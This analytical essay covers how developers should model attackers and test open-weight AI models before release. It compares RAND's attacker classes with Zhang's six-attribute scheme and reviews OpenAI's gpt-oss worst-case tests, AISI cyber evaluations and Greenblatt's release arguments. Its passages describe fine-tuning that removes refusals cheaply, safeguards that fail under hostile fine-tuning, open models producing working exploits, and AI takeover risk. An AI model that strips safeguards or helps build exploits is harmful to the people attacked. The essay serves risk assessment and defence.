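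Running costs limit what users can do with the copies that remain. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the best open models of 2026, is nearly 70 times as large. Somebody could publish an altered copy of it, but most people who downloaded the copy would lack the hardware to run it. Commercial hosts were little help in 2025. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, offered 529 that October, and Sokhansanj found only one altered model among them. The best altered copies may therefore be usable only by people who can afford a cluster of processors.

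A downloaded model also does not come with materials. It gives users no domain knowledge beyond what it can explain, so they may not recognise when it is wrong. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. These checks would work the same way whichever model the customer had used.

Their actor types don't reflect these differences, because they rank people only by what they can do to a model. A trained microbiologist and a teenager are both ordinary users if neither can code.

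## Attackers whose money, skill and time do not rise together

RAND's classes would not separate the microbiologist from the teenager either. On its scale, skill rises with headcount, money and time. That works reasonably well for break-ins, because a bigger and richer operation can usually hire better hackers. But misuse of a released model may depend on knowledge of biology, chemistry or one particular target, and a person can have a lot of that knowledge and very little money.

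### The members of OC3

RAND acknowledges that all five classes are diverse and that OC3 is the most mixed, since it includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The definition of SL3 adds industrial spies and gives a senior member of the company's research team as its example of an insider.

RAND grouped these attackers by the cost of defending against them, but the measures that stop them overlap only in part, so SL3 includes every measure needed against any of them. A company at SL3 limits how many employees can work with the weights and reduces the exposed software that an outside gang could attack. This is a sound way to build defences, since the company doesn't know which kind of attacker it will face.

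RAND's feasibility scores reflect whichever member of a class is best at each attack, so the scores in the OC3 column can describe different attackers. A syndicate is presumably best at finding unknown software flaws, and an employee at abusing access that the company approved. Security teams can use these combined scores because they have to block each attack no matter who attempts it. But an analyst who treats "OC3" as one person misusing a model would be imagining someone with a syndicate's money, an employee's inside knowledge and a terrorist's willingness to kill.

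The rule that each class includes the capacities of those below it also applies only to the class as a whole. A disgruntled employee in OC3 may be a worse hacker than the lone professional in OC2. RAND notes that SL2 does not cover insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Someone with the right access but little money and modest skill can therefore defeat security that would stop most professionals.

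The grouping makes sense for theft, but it depends on the cost of defending an AI company, and that cost is irrelevant once the weights are public. OC3 includes both ransomware gangs, which want money, and terrorist organisations, which may want casualties. A model that is very good at virology could be very useful to the terrorists and useless to the gangs.

### Six attributes

Zhang proposes to rate attackers on six attributes separately. Five of the attributes have five tiers and one has four.

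| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to use, host, extend or modify an AI model | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Does things the field did not think possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI's help | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | One person, or a cluster of up to four, doing everything | An institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
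| Operational infrastructure | Physical and digital assets the attacker already has | Whatever the public can get | Large, lasting facilities, such as high-containment laboratories |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Duration of the effort, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months |

RAND's definitions were one of four sources for the attributes. They already included grades for money and time, and the idea that headcount and structure matter also came from them. The other sources were a later RAND report on the biological capabilities of AI agents, a 2001 study of deterring terrorism with CBRN weapons, and the Cyber Kill Chain, which is the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage account of an intrusion. Prior domain knowledge comes from the work on biosecurity and weapons of mass destruction, which is based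 on the assumption that an attacker needs some grounding in the subject.

Zhang uses "technical sophistication" to mean skill with AI models, whereas RAND's lower classes measure skill in information security. In Zhang's scheme, the hacking ability of someone who uses a model for a cyberattack counts as domain knowledge. RAND needed only one kind of skill at the lower levels because it was considering break-ins.

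Domain knowledge is also harder to buy than most of what the OC definitions list. Zhang draws on *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by S. B. Ouagrham-Gormley, which distinguishes novices, people with advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of weapons work, and experts with both. The book identifies tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by practice that can't be fully written down, as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A gang with money can buy a finished hacking tool, but it can't buy tacit knowledge in the same way. The assumption that skill rises with budget is therefore weaker for biology than for hacking.

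How a model helps also depends on what its user already knows. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University, Batalis lists two common worries about AI and biology: that it lowers information barriers, and that it helps people design new threats. Lower barriers matter most to someone who knows little, while help with design is more useful to someone who could already do a good part of the work.

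### The boundaries for money and time

The tiers for money and time are the easiest to compare with the OC classes.

| Tier | Money | OC budget in this range | Time | OC duration in this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | OC1 | Under a day | None |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | OC2, and the bottom of OC3 | A day to a week | OC1 |
| 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | OC3 | A week to a month | OC2 |
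| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | OC4 | One to six months | OC3 |
| 5 | Over $10 million | OC5 | Over six months | OC4 and OC5 |

Zhang set the boundaries between the money tiers by looking for clusters in what attackers had spent, then checked them against the prices of computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The cheapest case is the stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010, which cost at most $75. The second tier includes a failed attempt to bomb German trains in 2006 and rent for a bench in a shared commercial laboratory. An in-house pathology laboratory falls in the third tier and a mobile high-containment laboratory in the fourth. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because such expensive operations are rare and their finances are hard to reconstruct.

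Three of the four boundaries, at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million, match RAND's budgets. The data may support these boundaries, but they are also round numbers in one of Zhang's main sources, so the match is weak evidence that the divisions in either scheme are natural. The schemes differ most at the top, where Zhang's fifth tier includes both Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million sarin programme and a state operation that costs $1 billion.

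For time, Zhang used two sets of records. The American Terrorism Study covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5 per cent of those took less than a day to plan. A quarter took up to 20 days, the next quarter up to 95, the third up to 285, and the rest longer. (Zhang also gives the interquartile range as 20 to about 95 days, which can't be right if these quartiles are, because the range should extend to 285.)

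The records for cyberattacks come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and show how long intruders were inside a network before anyone detected them. In 2025 the median was 14 days. About 42 per cent of intrusions went undetected for a week or less, 20 per cent for between a week and 30 days, 27 per cent for between 30 days and six months, and 12 per cent for longer.

The two datasets measure different phases of an attack. The terrorism records cover preparation, while Mandiant's figures start once the intruder is inside. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both as proxies. Mandiant's figures are the weaker proxy because they partly depend on how alert the victim is. An intruder caught after two days might have spent four months choosing the target. Zhang thinks AI may shorten attacks, so added fine divisions below a week as a sensible precaution. Neither dataset can confirm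 that expectation, since neither was designed to measure how long people plan when they use AI.

### Two attackers who fit no class

Zhang analyses two hypothetical attackers. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. The comparisons below with the OC classes are not Zhang's.

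| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Nearest OC class | Criminal group | Nearest OC class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | OC1 or OC2 | 5 | OC3 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | OC1 | $50,000 to $1 million | OC3 |
| Time | One to six months | OC3 | A day to a week | OC1 |
| Infrastructure | University laboratory | None | Bought hacking tools and rented machines | OC2 or OC3 |
| Domain knowledge | Graduate training in microbiology | None | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | OC1 |
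| Skill with AI | Runs a model independently | None | Builds software around models | None |

The researcher has the budget of an OC1 attacker and the time of an OC3 attacker. For judging whether this person could steal a closed model, OC1 is probably still the right class, since several months don't help much without any ability to hack. In the formula for the gain from release, *a* would be close to zero.

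The researcher's OC class doesn't indicate *v*, what the weights add. Graduate training most affects how this person could use a model, followed by the laboratory, but no OC definition covers either. RAND's access column refers to access to the organisation that holds the weights, so access to a university laboratory doesn't count. An analyst who knew only that the researcher was in OC1 would assume the same *v* as for a hobbyist hacker who knows no biology. Zhang expects AI to be of little use to the researcher as a source of knowledge but suggests it might help more with planning and logistics.

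The criminal group is nearly the reverse of the researcher, with an OC3 budget and an OC1 timescale. Multiplying headcount by time gives a rough measure of labour. If "several" means three in RAND's definitions, an OC1 operation takes 3 person-days, an OC2 operation 21, and an OC3 operation about 900. Five criminals working for a week put in 35. The group has as much money as an OC3 syndicate might have, but about 4 per cent of its labour. The researcher, on OC1's budget, can put in between 30 and 180 person-days, up to eight times as much as OC2's lone professional.

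A released model could change this balance, because it lets people turn money into work. AISI's attempts at cyber tasks cost about $10 each on average, so $50,000 would pay for about 5,000 attempts, and many could run at once with enough computing power. A rich, impatient group may therefore gain more from the weights than a patient one with no money to run them. Zhang emphasises that the model could also fill the group's gaps in knowledge about its targets.

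Those gaps involve a kind of knowledge that the six attributes leave out. Zhang defines domain knowledge by field, such as biology or offensive hacking, but the criminals lack knowledge of particular targets. A person can have one kind without the other. A former hospital technician may know nothing about writing malicious software, yet know which old machine connects to everything else and who has the password. His low score for domain knowledge in hacking would be misleading because it would not reflect what he knows about the hospital.

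Zhang's descriptions of the two attackers also don't match the ratings. The researcher is in the second tier for technical sophistication, which means running and controlling a model independently, but Zhang describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer interfaces, which is the first tier. The criminals have an "advanced" rating, but Zhang describes their fluency as "intermediate". They also rent their machines, although their infrastructure tier is for attackers who own and control what they use.

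The researcher's rating matters for open release because someone in the second tier could run a small published model in private, while someone in the first would have to send questions to a hosting company, which might notice them. If the scheme's own author can put an invented attacker in the wrong tier, two companies could easily disagree about which tier a real attacker belongs in.

### Skill in AI and skill in biology

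The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already separated these two skills in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* (2024). According to Zhang, its scheme distinguishes individuals from groups, then grades each on AI research, training foundation models, customising models, and biological research. An AI engineer with no laboratory experience and a virologist who has never written a program get opposite ratings, whereas RAND's scale would put both in a low class if neither could hack.

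The scheme also separates training a model from customising one, which matters for release because an attacker no longer needs to be able to train a foundation model once the weights are public. He needs to be able to customise one only if nobody has published a suitable altered copy. Other people's work on the model does less to replace his skill in biology than to replace his other abilities. Zhang's scheme is less precise here, because its fourth tier of technical sophistication includes both fine-tuning and training from scratch, which can differ in cost by a factor of thousands.

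Zhang mainly criticises the Centre's scheme for applying only to biology. The six attributes are meant to work for cyberattacks too, and they include money and time. But the Centre's list of four abilities may be more useful to a developer whose only serious worry is a pathogen.

Estimates of biological risk also tend to identify people by their training. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, converts capability test results into estimates of risk. Its main scenario is about how many STEM undergraduates AI might help. A developer can find out roughly how many people have that training, but nobody publishes a count of people in OC1.

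### The case for one scale

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale of increasing strength so that companies can match more dangerous models with stronger protection. Each security level includes the measures of those below it, so a company can also move up one level at a time.

RAND adds that companies left to define their own threats can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. Narrower standards, such as those for industrial control systems and cryptographic equipment, may trade some flexibility for clarity because the systems they cover have a lot in common. RAND thinks frontier AI models are similar enough to benefit from the same approach. It also acknowledges that a fixed list can distract an organisation from its particular needs.

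Attackers rated on six attributes can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four make 12,500 possible profiles. If two are picked at random, there is about a 10 per cent chance that one is at least as high as the other on every attribute. Real attackers' attributes are somewhat correlated, so the true figure would be higher. But Zhang's own two examples can't be ranked, because the researcher has more domain knowledge and time and the criminals have more of everything else. If a regulator told a company to withstand "everyone up to the researcher", the instruction would have no clear meaning.

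The evidence for the scheme is thin, too. Zhang developed it for a master's degree and checked it against thirteen conditions from a published method for building taxonomies, such as whether it is concise and whether its attributes overlap. The conditions are reasonable, but it was Zhang who judged whether the scheme met them. Zhang reports no trial in which different people rated the same attackers, or test of whether the ratings predict who benefits from a model. RAND's scale is also untested, but RAND consulted experts when developing it.

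Adding attributes would not necessarily solve this. Cyber Prep, a scheme from MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, rates attackers on intent, scope, timeframe and capabilities. It avoids the need for a single scale by also describing the defender along several dimensions, including governance and operations. RAND's definitions and Zhang's attributes both leave out intent. Zhang's researcher is dangerous because they want to kill people, but only the description mentions this, and a harmless colleague in the same laboratory could have identical ratings. An attribute for intent would distinguish the two, but it would also multiply the number of profiles again.

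RAND's five classes are the better approach to theft, because a company has to choose how much security to buy, and five steps are much easier to act on than thousands of profiles. But an open release gives everyone the weights, so the developer isn't choosing how strong an attacker to keep out. It has to decide whether the whole range of people who would use the weights makes the release too dangerous, and it can consider both the researcher and the criminals without ranking them.

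A developer can't consider all 12,500 profiles and doesn't need to. Zhang allows a profile to cover a range of tiers, such as every time horizon up to a month. The developer can also concentrate on the attributes that matter most for one kind of harm. For a biological attack with a model that anyone can rent by the token, those are probably domain knowledge and laboratory access. These two attributes give 20 combinations, several of which are implausible, such as a person with no knowledge of biology who runs a high-containment facility. For fraud, the developer would replace laboratory access with money and the number of people.

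## Which attacker to test for before a release

Once a developer has decided which attackers it is worried about, it still has to find out what its model would do for them. Its testers choose whether to alter the model first, how many tokens to allow, who will use the model, and which existing models to compare it with. With each choice, they assume something about the attacker, even if they don't say so.

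Developers mostly use three methods: automated tests, red-teaming (in which specialists try to get harmful help out of a model) and uplift trials with human participants. Zhang notes that each method involves its own assumptions about the attacker, and wants developers to write those assumptions down before testing, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. This is good advice, because a developer that sees the results first can choose whichever attacker makes the model look safe.

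The version of an open-weight model that developers test may not be the one people use. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training. No one is required to test the altered copy before people use it.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to address this problem before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to what an altered copy can do.

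They assumed an attacker with a strong knowledge of machine learning, the equipment for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), the ability to collect data on the harmful field, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for processor time. That budget matches OC4's, but the attacker's skills differ from OC4's. This attacker could do a great deal of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

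The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it public and internal biology questions. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. They chose this task because early experiments showed that it was where gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts.

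The altered model beat the experts' benchmark on long written questions about creating biological threats, but fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. The earlier figure from Zhang, 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model, may refer to a different version of gpt-oss. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

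For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. They gave it a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. The training raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early, problems that had little to do with hacking.

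An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, and on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, dated 5 August 2025, lists both models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

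The study's best feature is that it considered both an expert team that alters the model and a novice who might use the result. But no novices took part, and the researchers scored only the altered model, mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A model that answers well does not necessarily make its user competent.

"Worst case" is also too strong. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by giving the model the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. But they didn't alter the rival open models, so gpt-oss appears to add more than it did.

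METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, all limited to what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI adopted nine. At METR's recommendation, OpenAI stated more clearly what computing power, skill and data the assumed attacker had. But it has not published its criteria for "High", so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to meeting them.

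METR also notes a case outside the study's scope, in which a biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Without intending harm, the start-up could make the model more useful to a poisoner than any criminal could afford to make it.

CFG, a European think tank, objects that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own internal rules and without external oversight. METR's review only partly addresses the lack of oversight, because METR advised on methods and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. Hundreds of copies with the refusals removed have appeared since the release, so OpenAI was right to assume that somebody would make them.

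### Open models since gpt-oss

OpenAI's reassuring result on hacking no longer holds for open models in general. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had got. AISI's networks differ from OpenAI's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a model that gets this far can evidently manage its time and tools better than gpt-oss could.

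According to The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. An amateur with OC1's budget could pay for one such exploit if they knew how to use the model to develop it.

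Most developers of open models have not adapted their tests to open release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing practice suits closed models. They propose four approaches, PE1 to PE4, proportional to the distinct risks of open models. Of the 37 families of open models they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four and most met none. RAND published the review, but the review's summary does not use the OC classes.

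Limited computing power is part of the explanation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that tests involving fine-tuning need a lot of it, and that sites such as Hugging Face host far too many models for anyone to test them all this way. A developer releasing one model has a weaker reason for skipping these tests.

### The most anyone could extract

Concordia AI and Z.AI say that developers can judge a closed model by the system its customers use, with filters and monitoring in place, but should judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Testers get closer to the upper bound by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly.

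The rule also affects how a developer tests its safeguards. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who co-wrote the RAND review, says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that current techniques withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best. If a safeguard lasts for 200 steps, it will pass a test that simulates an attacker who gives up after 100. It will fail a test that simulates one who continues to 1,000, as people with a seven-figure budget will.

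Tse and colleagues think keeping hazardous material out of the training data is more durable, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned. But a user can still give the model hazardous documents to read, and a well-funded team can train it on them.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from altered copies without safeguards | Releases the weights in full, with documentation and follow-up |
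| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted or approved users, or hosts the model while it decides |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber risks | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

A developer can't place a model in the green zone by testing only the unaltered version, because the green zone's condition also covers altered copies. Otherwise, the boundaries between zones are a matter of judgement. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the model's capabilities, its likely users and the setting they will use it in against society's ability to absorb the harm. They give no formula for this, so two careful developers could place the same model in different zones.

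A framework that Z.AI helped write gives GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, so this is not an independent assessment. Z.AI cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find problems while it can still change its plans, and gives defenders a head start. Once the weights are out, the earlier restrictions no longer protect anyone, so the developer should be confident before the last stage that the model would be in the green zone without them.

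### Choosing the baseline

The gain formula measures only what a model adds to the closed services and open models people already have, so testers need a baseline as well as a score. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

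Attackers get only filtered access to those closed models, so GLM-5.2 could still help them even if it seems to add nothing by comparison. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without filters.

Suppose a new open model completes 68 of 100 harmful tasks and the best existing open model completes 60. The best closed model could complete 75, but its filters limit an attacker to 40. Compared with the closed model, the new model completes 7 fewer tasks if the filters are ignored and 28 more if they are counted. Without the release, the attacker would use the existing open model, so the release adds 8 tasks.

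The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, whereas AISI found it shrinking. This may be because AISI measured only hacking. A developer could still make its model seem more or less dangerous by choosing which benchmark to use.

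An attacker's desire for privacy also changes the comparison. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months when people use models through hosting services. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model in Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. An attacker who will only run models at home therefore has a much weaker baseline, so a small new model could help him a lot even if it offers nothing beyond what the best hosted models already provide.

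The 4 to 7 month gap AISI measured also applies to an attacker who uses the model largely as released, because AISI made no special effort to draw out more of the models' capabilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, and a fine-tuned copy could be closer to the frontier.

### Two test plans

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its new open model would help people break into company networks. It first plans a test for an OC2 attacker, a lone professional with $10,000 and several weeks. It then plans a test for a strong team that alters the model and a weak user who downloads the altered version. The amounts in this example are invented, except for the $10 cost per attempt, which is AISI's average from its earlier tests.

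| | OC2 attacker | Strong team and weak user |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | $2,000 of fine-tuning to remove refusals | $3 million of fine-tuning to remove refusals and improve hacking, with better tools added |
| Token budget | The remaining $8,000, or 800 attempts | $1,000 for each user, or 100 attempts; the team pays for its own tests separately |
| Participants | Professionals broadly capable in information security | Machine learning engineers to alter the model, then people who have never hacked anything |
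| Baseline | Similar professionals with existing open models and filtered closed ones | Similar novices with the best altered copies already online and filtered closed models |
| What it could miss | Copies that one person could not afford to make; people who can't hack | What professionals would do with the altered copy; whether a team would really publish it |

The professionals in the first plan might succeed at 55 per cent of tasks with existing models and 62 per cent with the new one, a gain of seven points. The novices in the second plan might succeed at 12 per cent of tasks with what is already online and 31 per cent with the team's altered copy, a gain of 19 points. A developer that ran only the first plan could accurately report the seven-point gain, but would not know that novices gain more.

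The second plan leaves a gap because professionals might do far better than novices with the altered copy. In SaferAI's risk models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The developer should therefore give both versions of the model to both groups. This requires more participants but no further fine-tuning, which is by far the largest expense.

A trial also has to be large enough to detect the gain. If each person attempts one task, a trial needs about 70 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 12 to 31 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A rise from 55 to 62 per cent needs about 770 per group. Few developers could recruit that many security professionals, and a developer learns very little from a small trial that finds no significant benefit for them.

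Neither plan would show what people could achieve a year later with better fine-tuning methods or software. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again when they change a model's training, tools or form of release, but a developer can't withdraw open weights if a later test goes badly. The second plan also creates a dangerous model that the developer has to guard from thieves. OpenAI did not release its altered version of gpt-oss.

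### If amateurs gain the most

Tests might find that amateurs gain the most, and the harm might be a pandemic instead of a break-in. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that even this would not be a conclusive reason to withhold the weights, although his estimate of the harm is very high.

Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. He expects open release of such models to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than if they all stayed closed and well guarded, though he stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open release would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a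 year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for 30,000 expected deaths, so the rest must come from a larger increase or from worse pandemics.

He values the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are worth that much. His case for release depends on a larger danger, that much more powerful AI systems might later escape human control. Open models let researchers outside the big companies study safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these effects probably save more lives than bioterrorism would take.

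Greenblatt can think so because one risk is so much larger than the other. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects perhaps 20 per cent of humanity to die from takeover and other causes linked to AI. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, 16,000 times his annual figure for deaths from open weights. A release that reduced the larger toll by 0.006 per cent would offset a year of deaths from open weights.

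But a release that raised the larger toll by 0.006 per cent would double the harm instead. Greenblatt concedes that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends on the direction of a tiny effect that nobody can measure, and people who think a takeover is very unlikely have little reason to accept that conclusion.

His advice is more cautious than his estimate. He doesn't campaign for open-weight releases, but thinks people who worry mainly about a takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. He would regard a release as "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate body had decided on it. The benefits of open models would shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed ones. He expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research considerably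 or copy themselves and survive without human help.

Greenblatt applied the argument to OpenAI's model in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation but save more lives in the long run. He added that the expected death toll would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if other developers were always at least as careful as OpenAI. Other open models therefore reduce OpenAI's share of the harm, but they don't make the world safer.

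He also saw perhaps a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, although the study placed it below that threshold. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Others think the danger Greenblatt describes is further off. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports the argument that the practical obstacles to building a biological or nuclear weapon are much greater than those to attacking software. This is a good reason to run trials in which novices do laboratory work, since a model's score on written questions is weak evidence about those obstacles. Greenblatt thinks stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

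### Help for defenders

Open release also helps people who protect computers. According to @IT, when Hugging Face came under attack, it tried to use closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it turned to Z.AI's GLM, an open model.

Zhang doubts that the balance favours defenders. An attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them, and defenders can't yet fully trust AI tools in the systems most likely to be attacked. With the Firefox exploits, for example, anyone who had GLM-5.3 could study the published fixes, but only Mozilla could deliver them to its users sooner.

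A developer can measure the help to defenders the same way as the help to attackers. In the example above, it could give hospital IT staff the new model, ask them to find and repair flaws, and compare their results with those of similar staff who have only existing models. If the hospital staff also gained 19 points, the gains wouldn't cancel out, because a novice can try many hospitals and needs only one to have missed a flaw.
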